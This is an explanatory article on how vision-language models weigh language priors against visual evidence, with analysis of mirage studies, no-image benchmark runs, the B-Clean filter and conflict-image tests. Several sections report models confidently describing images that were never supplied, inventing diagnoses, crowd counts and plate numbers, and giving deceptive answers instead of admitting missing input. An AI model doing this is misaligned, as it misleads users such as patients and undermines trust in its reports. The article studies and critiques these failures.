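# Separating language-model priors from visual evidence when AI systems describe images

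## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to read medical scans and documents, describe photographs, and help robots and cars interpret their surroundings. The model's text draws on both the image and what the model learned in training about what such images usually show. A description that relies mostly on what the model learned in training can be fluent and detailed but wrong. Researchers have built a range of tests to tell the two sources apart.

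*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses a picture of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model asked what is on the shoulder may answer "parrot", because pirates usually have parrots there. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, favoured "eagle" for this picture but switched to "parrot" when the experimenters turned the eagle grey. Both answers read equally well, so working out where an answer came from requires knowing where the image and the expectations each enter the model.

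### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs are language models with a vision part attached. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of one example, Google's Gemma 3. The model takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder also passes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of feathers can include information about the surrounding wing. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors, leaving 256.

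The connector then maps those vectors into the language model's input space. In Gemma 3, the connector is a single linear projection. Each output vector is called an image token, as is the vector at the same position in any later layer. Words, or pieces of words, enter the language model as vectors of the same length, so the model can process the image and the question as one sequence, with the image tokens first.

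The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In every layer each position gathers information from other positions and runs the result through learned weights. After the last layer, the language head, a large matrix, turns the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. (Researchers can also apply the language head to vectors from earlier layers, a trick known as the logit lens.)

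Attaching a vision encoder to a language model takes surprisingly little training. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. Captions from their nine models averaged 6.0 out of 10 from an automatic grader, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished product. The captions were mediocre, but the language models that wrote them had no training on images, so anything their weights held about pirates, for example, came from text.

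### What the question can and cannot reach

Language models write from left to right, so their designers stop each position from drawing on later ones. This is causal masking, and *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) spells out the rule for image tokens followed by text. When position i gathers information, the model computes a relevance score for every position j and adds a mask value M(i, j):

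M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise.

A softmax then turns the totals into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so later positions get no weight.

When the image precedes the question, the vectors at the image tokens are the same in every layer whatever the user asks. This is useful to anyone looking for visual evidence inside a model, because the wording of the question cannot have affected those vectors. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) concludes that image tokens in such models encode only information available from the image.

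That seems slightly too strong. The mask keeps the question from influencing the image tokens, but the language model's weights still transform those tokens at every layer. Because those weights come largely from text, the model's general expectations could still shift a token near the pirate's hat towards things that usually accompany pirates.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of the question and image affects image tokens in Qwen3-VL. It compared the image tokens from a full prompt with those from the image alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image and 0.86 when it came first, falling to 0.62 in the most affected patches. The average was below 1 even with the image before the question because the prompt also included a system message, which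 came before the image and so could influence it. An evaluator who wants image tokens unaffected by text therefore has to check everything that precedes the image. Putting the question first also made answers worse (27.0% against 35.1% on a strict benchmark score), and most developers recommend putting the image first.

Some models use different attention rules. Gemma 3 lets each image token draw on both earlier and later image tokens, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, but not on the question. *PaliGemma* (2024) presents a model that applies no causal mask across the image and prompt, so the question does change the image tokens. T5Gemma 2 feeds image tokens into a bidirectional encoder, where they can also draw on any accompanying text.

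Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention instead of putting image tokens in its sequence. In this design, one of the standard ones Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, extra layers let the text positions take information directly from the image encoder's vectors. The question changes how much weight each patch gets but doesn't change the patch vectors.

Other models have no separate encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with one matrix of 35 million parameters, applied to raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels. The language model's own layers then have to process the image, which largely removes the boundary between what the vision part supplied and what the language model added. Outsiders cannot tell which design some commercial systems use. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes,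 for example, that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture.

### The language prior

Given a question q and an image I, the model assigns each possible answer y a probability P(y | q, I). The language prior, P(y | q), is the probability it would assign using only the question and its training.

A model can rely on an image to varying degrees, even though its answer is a single word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the picture the model gives "parrot" a probability of 0.70 and "eagle" 0.01, and that with the picture it gives them 0.50 and 0.40. The image has made "eagle" forty times as probable, but the model still answers "parrot". The model has not ignored the image, but its answer did not come from the image either.

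Papers use the term "language prior" in different ways. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses it to mean how heavily a model relies on textual patterns, which is a property of the model's behaviour rather than a distribution over answers. The paper also distinguishes questions that need the image from questions that can be answered from text alone. Priors can be useful. Most pirates with a bird do have a parrot, and a model with no expectations would be bad at reading blurred signs.

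The trouble is that an answer can be correct without resting on the image, and can rest on the image without being correct. That gives four cases:

| | Answer rests on the image | Answer rests on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The picture shows an eagle. The model picks up its shape and answers "eagle". | The picture shows a parrot. The model answers "parrot", as it would for any pirate. |
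| **Wrong** | The picture shows an eagle. The model confuses its outline with a hawk's and answers "hawk". | The picture shows an eagle. The model answers "parrot". |

An accuracy score counts the two upper cells together. The upper right cell is the more troublesome one, because checking answers against the truth will never expose it, and the same behavior produces the errors in the lower right cell when a picture is unusual. Many answers may fall in the upper right cell. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a set of models on 960 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 94% with the image and from 49 to 60% without it. Lucky guesses account for part of the accuracy without the image, and a model that can answer without the image may still use it when it is there, so we can't tell from these figures which cell an individual answer belongs in. They do show that a correct answer is weak evidence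 that the model used the image.

This problem predates today's VLMs. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers trained small networks for visual question answering, a task that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) launched at scale in *VQA* with about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. The networks were good at guessing answers from the question alone. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a version that received only the question scored 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best version with the image. People guessing without the image scored 7.86%, presumably because they had not learned which answers were common in the dataset. Researchers responded by rebalancing the data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar images that call for different answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) rearranged the data so that the common answers in training were no longer the common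 ones in the test. Every existing model in that comparison lost considerable accuracy, and some changed rank.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A wrong answer is not enough to identify what went wrong inside the model. Veikherman and colleagues use the example of a model that reports a red traffic light as green. The model's internal vectors may never have held the information that the light was red, which is a representation failure. Or the vectors may have held it and the model failed to use it in writing the answer, which is a utilisation failure. A representation failure calls for a better vision encoder, while a utilisation failure calls for better ways of finding and using what the encoder already supplies.

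Either failure could make the model call the eagle a parrot. The evidence for an eagle may never have reached the image tokens, leaving the model with only its expectations, or it may be there but outweighed by the prior. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the second kind, utilisation failures, makes up 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both are fairly small models, tested on questions about colour, material and shape, so the percentages may not hold for other models or questions.

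*Read Before You Use* (2026) found a similar split in models that answer from a stored memory of images and text. In 28.9 to 32.2% of cases, the model correctly answered every check question about the relevant evidence but got the main question wrong. In another 8.1 to 10.2%, it failed the checks but got the main question right, much like the upper right cell of the table.

A utilisation failure can also come from a general bias towards answering "yes" or choosing the first option, rather than from a prior about a particular subject, such as pirates or traffic lights. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that a gap between what a model encodes and what it answers is not evidence of a deeper failure if adjusting the output scores is enough to close it.

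### Where the priors come from

The best evidence on origins comes from a large set of controlled experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch on text alone, in five sizes from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and varied the training text, which came from 16 sources including code, law, literature, food writing and general web pages. They then turned each language model into a VLM the same way, using a ready-made vision encoder, a connector and a fixed set of image-and-text training examples, and scored the VLMs on 16 visual benchmarks. Differences between the VLMs therefore come from the text.

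Raising the share of reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics, science) kept improving visual scores until it reached about 75% of the mix. Text that describes how things look helped only at first. The trend for reasoning about images was nearly the same with three different vision encoders, which suggests that this ability comes from the language model. Perception depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images, and broad web text was the only text source that clearly improved it.

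Han and colleagues conclude that visual priors have at least two parts, one for perception and one for reasoning. The correlations behind that split are modest (0.37 and 0.33 within the two groups of tasks). In their search for the best text mix, average accuracy ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and they used one random seed throughout, so the exact mix deserves less weight than the overall pattern. Their term "prior" also covers useful knowledge and ability. They show that text alone teaches a model a lot about the visual world, but they do not test how often that knowledge overrides a picture.

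In one side experiment, before the normal training with images, the team trained two models on similar visual questions with the images removed. Overall scores on the visual benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 38.2% for one model and from 38.6% to 39.6% for the other. Scores rose most on knowledge questions and fell on reading text and charts, where guessing helps least. Part of the gain may come from learning the task's format early. The team still advises against making this standard practice, because it encourages mirages, which are confident descriptions of images that nobody supplied.

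All of this concerns VLMs that start from an already trained language model. When a model learns from text and images together, it is much harder to tell which of the two an expectation came from, but the model can still rely heavily on priors after ordinary training. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models of this kind and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On document images, the loss of a model without an encoder fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement was in predicting language.

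Larger encoder-free models, such as Gemma 4 12B, extract far more from the same documents. The small models also extracted more with a pretrained encoder, which let the real image cut the loss on documents by 47%, compared with 6 to 8% without one. With that encoder, accuracy on the digits in answers about documents was 62% when the model had no document to read and 90% when it had the image.

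## Running the model without the image

The simplest way to estimate a model's language prior is to give the model the same prompt without the image, which is called a no-image run. If the model answers "parrot" to a question about a pirate without seeing an image, the same answer with a photograph is weak evidence that the photograph shows a parrot.

Evaluators can run this test without access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems. However, the different ways of removing the image measure different things.

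### Four ways to remove a picture

| What the evaluator sends | What the result measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no mention of a missing image | Whether the model points out the gap and, if it doesn't, which answer the text leads to | A prompt that demands an answer leaves no room to point out the gap |
| The question, a note that the image is missing, and a request to guess | What the model can work out from the text when the prompt admits there is no image | The score can understate how much the text gives away |
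| The question and a blank image | Much the same as the first, for models that need an image in their input | A grey rectangle is also a picture, and an odd one |
| The question and a different image | Whether the answer depends on which picture the model gets | The model may answer from the new picture, so this is not a clean measure of the prior |

A blank image is sometimes the only option. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) ran a dozen open models without images in *Ill-Posed by Design*. One of them, Molmo-7B-D, returned an empty answer to every question, so they sent it a uniform grey picture instead.

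### Describing pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied the silent version most fully in *Mirage*. They wrote a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the questions as plain text with no system prompt. If a question could pass as general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image.

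GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60% across the categories.

The responses were specific. When the same microscope slide image was missing, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that were correct for the tissue it named. Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly ninety-eight people in a missing image of a crowd and the plate number "BYR 3342" in a missing image of a car. The reasoning that accompanies such answers looks like reasoning about a real image, so mirages are hard to detect by reading it.

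A mirage rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, and small changes to the prompt moved it a lot. When Asadi and colleagues added a stock instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates of 90 to 100%. The consumer chat apps produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces did, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" raised their rates to similar levels. The worst case in practice is probably software that reports an attachment in every request, even when the upload failed.

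The measure is a bit crude. Any response that neither hedges nor mentions the missing image counts as a mirage, even if it describes nothing. Each category has only ten questions, so one response moves a category's rate by ten percentage points, and the overall average is much more reliable than the rate for any one category. The questions also falsely imply that there is an image, with phrases like "this chest X-ray", but a user whose upload has failed would write the same thing.

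The team also looked at which diseases appear in medical mirages. It told Gemini-3-Pro that one image was attached and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. It repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: skin moles, heart tracings (ECGs), brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases combined outnumbered them. Common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

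The skew towards disease may reflect frequencies the model learned accurately rather than a bias towards alarm. People who photograph a mole and ask for a diagnosis are often worried about it, and the teaching cases on medical websites mostly show disease. A fabricated melanoma diagnosis is just as harmful to the person who receives it under either explanation. The experiment covers only one model and one wording.

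### Missing-image tests at the laboratories

OpenAI ran a version of this test on its own models for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often a model gave a response that a classifier labelled deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5's thinking model. OpenAI had trained the newer model for this situation by removing important content, including images, from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

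The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the prompt fixes the form of the answer:

| Chart questions with the image removed | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes the rise to GPT-5.2 giving more weight to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which conflict with admitting that the image is missing. This explains only part of the rise, because GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 with lenient prompts. The strict wording made no difference to GPT-5.1. On real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's measured deception rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, so a model's general deception rate can improve while its missing-image rate gets much worse.

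OpenAI's later system cards approach deception differently. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report estimates of deception based on prompts that resemble everyday ChatGPT use, where missing images are presumably rare. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests for deceiving users, one on coding and one on tasks that need an unavailable search tool. The search test is the closest to a missing-image test. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. Astra's lower rate is encouraging, but GPT-5.2's results are a reason not to assume that honesty about one kind of missing input carries over to another.

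Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of "input hallucinations". According to an online summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, part of the test uses prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, so the missing input isn't always an image.

### How much of a benchmark score survives

Mirage rates concern whether a model admits that there is no picture. A separate question is how many answers it gets right anyway. For this, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images, and defined the mirage score as

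mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

Each model averaged 70 to 80% across the benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were near the top.

The prompts told the model to select exactly one answer, so saying that the image was missing was not an acceptable response. Several prompts also named the benchmark, and in a side experiment, naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's no-image accuracy on both benchmarks tested. This suggests that some of the accuracy comes from training on the benchmark or on material about it. These conditions are reasonable for testing how well a model can answer from the text alone, but they make the scores a poor guide to what a model would do for an ordinary user.

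The ratio also gives credit for luck. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 got 877 right without the images, or 43.9%, against 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 0.67. Random picks would have earned 20% in either condition. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/5. Solving for k gives 30% without images and 57% with them, and the ratio of those two is 0.52. (Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies before dividing gives the same result.)

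| MedXpertQA-MM | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Chance matters even more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark on which the team used only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing scores about 50%. A hypothetical model that scored 70% with images would have a mirage score of 0.71 even if the questions contained no clues to the answers. Chance alone may explain some of the high mirage scores on medical benchmarks.

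The paper also makes the stronger claim that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Its own counts include exceptions. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run, but "every" is too strong. The model with the best accuracy on these benchmarks also had the lowest mirage scores.

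Even after correcting for chance, models get many answers from the text alone. In one of the paper's experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On ReXVQA questions held out from training, the model beat every leading VLM in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand.

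This result seriously undermines the benchmark, but it reveals less about the VLMs. The small model had 100,000 examples from which to learn the benchmark's patterns, such as which findings its questions cover and how its wrong options differ from its right ones. Radiologists don't study such patterns to prepare for reading an X-ray. The result does show that a high ReXVQA score is not, on its own, evidence that a system can read X-rays.

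### When the prompt admits that the image is missing

Benchmark builders use no-image runs to weed out questions that can be answered from the text alone. They commonly tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this guess mode with what they call mirage mode, in which the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. The guess-mode prompt had two extra sentences, one stating that the image had been removed and one asking for a best guess and the reason for it.

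Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode did better in 5, and the two tied in 2. If the modes were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 28 untied subjects would occur only about once in a thousand times. The result is surprising because the guess-mode prompt describes the task more accurately.

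The team interprets the results as evidence that the model operates in two modes. In guess mode, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. In mirage mode, it proceeds as if there were an image and makes up a description that fits, drawing on patterns in the benchmark that it would not otherwise use. The team acknowledges that it inferred this from the model's behaviour. A more mundane explanation is that the extra sentences also ask for a written reason, and another is that the word "guess" may lead to less thorough work. A third condition that asked for a reason without mentioning the missing image would help separate these explanations.

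A benchmark builder who screens questions in guess mode will probably keep some that a model can answer from the text alone. MMMU-Pro is a refined version of an older benchmark, and its builders filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of its 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without the images, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

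### Filtering benchmarks with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison without images, and without telling the models that the images are missing. It then removes every question that any of the models answered correctly and compares the models, this time with images, on the remaining questions. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, B-Clean removed 74.3% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, 75.3% in MMMU-Pro and 77.0% in MicroVQA.

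The three quarters of questions that the filter removed are not necessarily all faulty, because it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models each pick at random among five options, the probability that all three miss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the filter would remove 49% of a benchmark even if its text gave no clues to the answers. With ten models, it would remove 89%. The paper does caution that high removal rates needn't mean poor questions, though it attributes them to leaked data and hidden statistics rather than to luck.

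Luck alone does not explain the 74.3%, which is still well above 49%. It also does not explain why the models tended to succeed on the same questions. If their successes on MedXpertQA-MM had been independent, at the rates in the table above, 17.7% of the questions would have survived, but 25.7% did. The overlap could arise if some questions revealed the answer, or if the models shared habits such as preferring the longest option.

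Accuracy with images mostly fell on the filtered benchmarks:

| With images, before and after filtering | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The selection by itself lowers the second number in each cell, so that number shouldn't be read as the model's real visual ability. Suppose a model answers 100 five-option questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. It gets 50 right from the picture, and on the other 50 it gives the answer it would have given without the picture, which is right one time in five. It scores 50 + 10 = 60%. Removing the 20 questions on which its no-image answer was right, 10 from each half, leaves 40 that it answers correctly from the picture and 40 that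 it gets wrong. Its score drops to 50%, even though it uses pictures as well as before.

(The drop is smaller if the fallback answer varies from one run to the next, since a lucky answer in the no-image run would then say little about the run with the image.)

This effect seems to explain GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. Hard visual questions should lower a model's score only to about chance, but a filter that removes questions the model guessed correctly can easily push it lower.

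The paper also reports that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes are tiny. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models swapped places. They were about eight questions apart out of 2,000 before filtering and about ten out of 514 after it. The team presents B-Clean as a relative comparison among the models used for filtering and warns against comparing the results with those of other models. That warning matters because a model that took no part in the filtering keeps all the answers it got right by luck.

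### Two benchmarks that point in opposite directions

No-image accuracy is not always high. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. They kept the original question for each image and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four more, ranging from a harder rewrite of the original to a question based on the image alone. They tested eleven VLMs with the images, and also tested six of those, all open models of modest size, without the images.

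The six models scored 40 to 69% on the original questions with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Across all question types, their scores without images were roughly 1 to 9%. Singla and colleagues conclude that models can't answer these questions from textual priors.

That holds for these six models, but the commercial models, which have far more knowledge to draw on, were not tested without images. The question format probably matters too. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so a floor below 10% means either that the questions were hard to guess correctly or that the models often declined to answer. *Mirage* tested stronger models and mostly used multiple-choice questions, so both studies can be right.

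Every model did worst on the questions that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote from the image alone, but this may partly be because some of the right answers were hard to settle. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the proposed answers to these questions, compared with 12 to 22% for the other new questions.

Meivar and colleagues found nearly the opposite, on a task that seems to need the picture more than most. They asked for the sizes of objects in photographs, such as the height of a microwave, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. A single photograph isn't enough to determine an object's size, because a small object close to the camera looks the same as a large one further away. The model also has to use other knowledge, such as how tall microwaves usually are.

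On 331 measurements from 70 everyday scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% from the question alone. The best of the 12 open VLMs scored 30.8% with the photograph, and a person who estimated from the photographs scored 39.3%. The gap between ChatGPT and the best VLM is about 20 questions, which sampling error could fairly easily produce. On a larger set of 10,482 measurements of nine common types of object, ChatGPT scored 32.4% and only two VLMs beat it, Qwen3-VL-235B (38.9%) and Qwen3.5-397B (43.6%).

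The comparison is also between different models. ChatGPT's score shows how well a model can do on this task with good general knowledge, but it doesn't measure the language prior of any of the open VLMs. To measure that, the team ran each VLM without the image, and even the best of these runs scored lower than ChatGPT on both sets.

They then checked whether the VLMs were using the photographs at all, with a variant of the different-image test. They first greyed out everything in the photograph except the object the question was about, then everything except another object from the same scene, keeping the question the same. Accuracy dropped clearly in 8 of the 12 models. The largest drop, 20.3 points, was in Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the two models that tied for best on the everyday scenes. So a VLM can score below a text-only model and still depend heavily on what the picture shows.

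### Whether a model that can do without the image ignores it

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of current AI, takes the Stanford results as a sign that something is deeply wrong. He infers that many jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive.

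Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images." They object that current benchmarks often can't be used to determine whether a model did. Their own data contain good evidence of image use. Without the images, each of the three models failed all 428 questions left in the filtered MMMU-Pro, but with them the models scored between 67 and 73%, a difference that lucky guesses can't explain.

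The mirage score is closer to an upper limit on the share of correct answers that owe nothing to the image than to a measure of that share. GPT-5.1 got 43.9% of MedXpertQA-MM right without images and 65.5% right with them. If every question it got right without images was also one it got right with them, the overlap is 67% of its correct answers with images, which is the mirage score. The smallest possible overlap is 43.9 + 65.5 − 100 = 9.4% of the questions, or 14% of those correct answers, so the published totals are consistent with anything from 14% to 67%. An evaluator who records both answers to each question can calculate the exact figure.

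Even the exact figure would not show that the model ignored the image on those questions. The no-image run is more useful for showing that the image made the difference, which it does when a model reliably fails without the image and succeeds with it. If the model's answers hardly change without the image, its descriptions deserve little trust as reports on the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing answers with and without the image while a system is in use, as a companion system for heart scans does.

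When a photograph shows a pirate with a parrot, the image and the prior both lead the model to answer "parrot", so comparing runs with and without the image can't separate their effects. A photograph of a pirate with an eagle makes this possible because the image and the prior lead to different answers.

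## Showing images that contradict what the model expects

A conflict image, such as the pirate with an eagle, shows something other than what the language prior predicts, so an evaluator can tell from its answer whether the model relied on the picture or the prior.

### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the question without an image and confirm that the model prefers the prior's answer ("parrot"). If it doesn't, the picture is not a conflict for this model.
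2. Ask again with the conflict image.
3. Score both answers, "eagle" and "parrot".
4. Subtract the score of the prior-supported answer from the score of the image-supported answer. The result is the margin, and a positive margin means that the image won. Over many conflict images, the share that the image wins is the image-win rate.
5. Repeat with a blank image. The wins should disappear.

The scores are usually logits, the raw outputs of the language head. The difference between two logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the invented example from earlier, the model gave "parrot" 0.70 and "eagle" 0.01 without the picture, a margin of ln(0.01/0.70) = −4.2. With the picture it gave them 0.50 and 0.40, a margin of −0.2. The picture moved the margin 4.0 towards "eagle", but the model still answered "parrot". The image-win rate counts this only as a loss, so the margin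 is worth recording too.

The first step can remove many pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell assembled 2,320 conflicts, 500 of them from WHOOPS, a benchmark of synthetic images that defy common sense. For each model, between 75 and 109 of those 500 turned out not to be conflicts, because the model didn't prefer the supposedly expected answer to begin with.

The blank image guards against a different mistake, which is crediting a win to what the picture shows when adding any picture might have changed the model's text-only answer. When Vankadaru and DuTell replaced the image with a uniform grey one for three LLaVA-family models, 90 to 99% of the wins disappeared.

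### How often the image wins

The eleven open models in the study have 3 to 12 billion parameters and cover eight architectures. Their answers matched the image on 64 to 82% of the WHOOPS conflicts and the expected answer on the rest.

The rates look very different on the study's other sources. ViLP pairs each question with one picture that fits the expectation and others that contradict it. Visual CounterFact shows objects in the wrong colour or at the wrong size.

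| Image-win rate | WHOOPS | ViLP | Visual CounterFact (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Idefics2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Idefics2 had the highest image-win rate of the eleven models on WHOOPS but was 26 points behind Llama 3.2 on ViLP. An image-win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which image set it was measured on.

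Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models on WHOOPS. Answers matched the image 90% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95% for Gemini 4 Argon. Heavy blur lowered those rates to 76%, 84% and 91%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the ones for open models, because the commercial models completed each statement freely instead of having two fixed answers scored, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in nine replies that matched neither answer. WHOOPS has also been public since 2023, so some of its images may have been in the models' training data. Even the best model gave the expected answer for about 15 of some 300 pictures that contradicted it.

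### Clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell then asked what tips the balance. They blurred the images or added noise in steps, and fitted this formula to each model's decisions:

logit P = a log τ − b π + c

P is the probability that the model gives the image's answer rather than the prior's, and logit P is its log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The precision τ measures how clear the image is. For a blur of σ pixels, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), so a clean image has a precision of 1. The prior's strength π is how much the model favors the prior's answer over the image's answer when it sees no image, measured relative to a typical conflict. The weights a and b set how much precision and prior strength matter, and c sets the overall level.

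LLaVA-1.5 has a = 0.31 and an image-win rate of 0.734 on clean images, which is a log-odds of ln(0.734/0.266) = 1.015. A blur of σ = 4 gives a precision of 1/17. If the logarithm is natural, the blur changes the log-odds by 0.31 × ln(1/17) = −0.88, leaving 0.14, which is a probability of about 0.53.

The same calculation for other blur levels can be set against what the model did:

| Blur σ | Precision τ | Predicted image-win rate | Measured |
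|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 (starting point) | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 0.53 | not tested |
| 5 | 1/26 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1/65 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The model tolerates mild blur better than the formula predicts and then gets worse faster. At σ = 4 the true rate is probably nearer 0.6 than 0.53. (Part of the mismatch comes from starting at the clean rate. The fitted formula chooses its own c to suit all the levels at once, including the noise.)

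The prior works the same way. LLaVA-1.5 has b = 0.22, so a prior 2 units stronger than usual lowers the predicted rate on a clean image from 0.73 to 0.64. Both weights were positive on all eleven models, and only Gemma 3's weight for the prior could not be distinguished from zero. The two effects seem to add independently in most of the fits, so a clearer image helps whether the prior is weak or strong.

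The formula gets the direction of each effect right but predicts outcomes poorly. Clarity and prior strength together explain only 3 to 10% of the deviance on conflicts held out of the fitting. Deviance measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. Given one conflict where the model followed the image and one where it didn't, the formula ranks them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed system could use the two cues to flag risky queries, but at this accuracy the flag would miss many of them.

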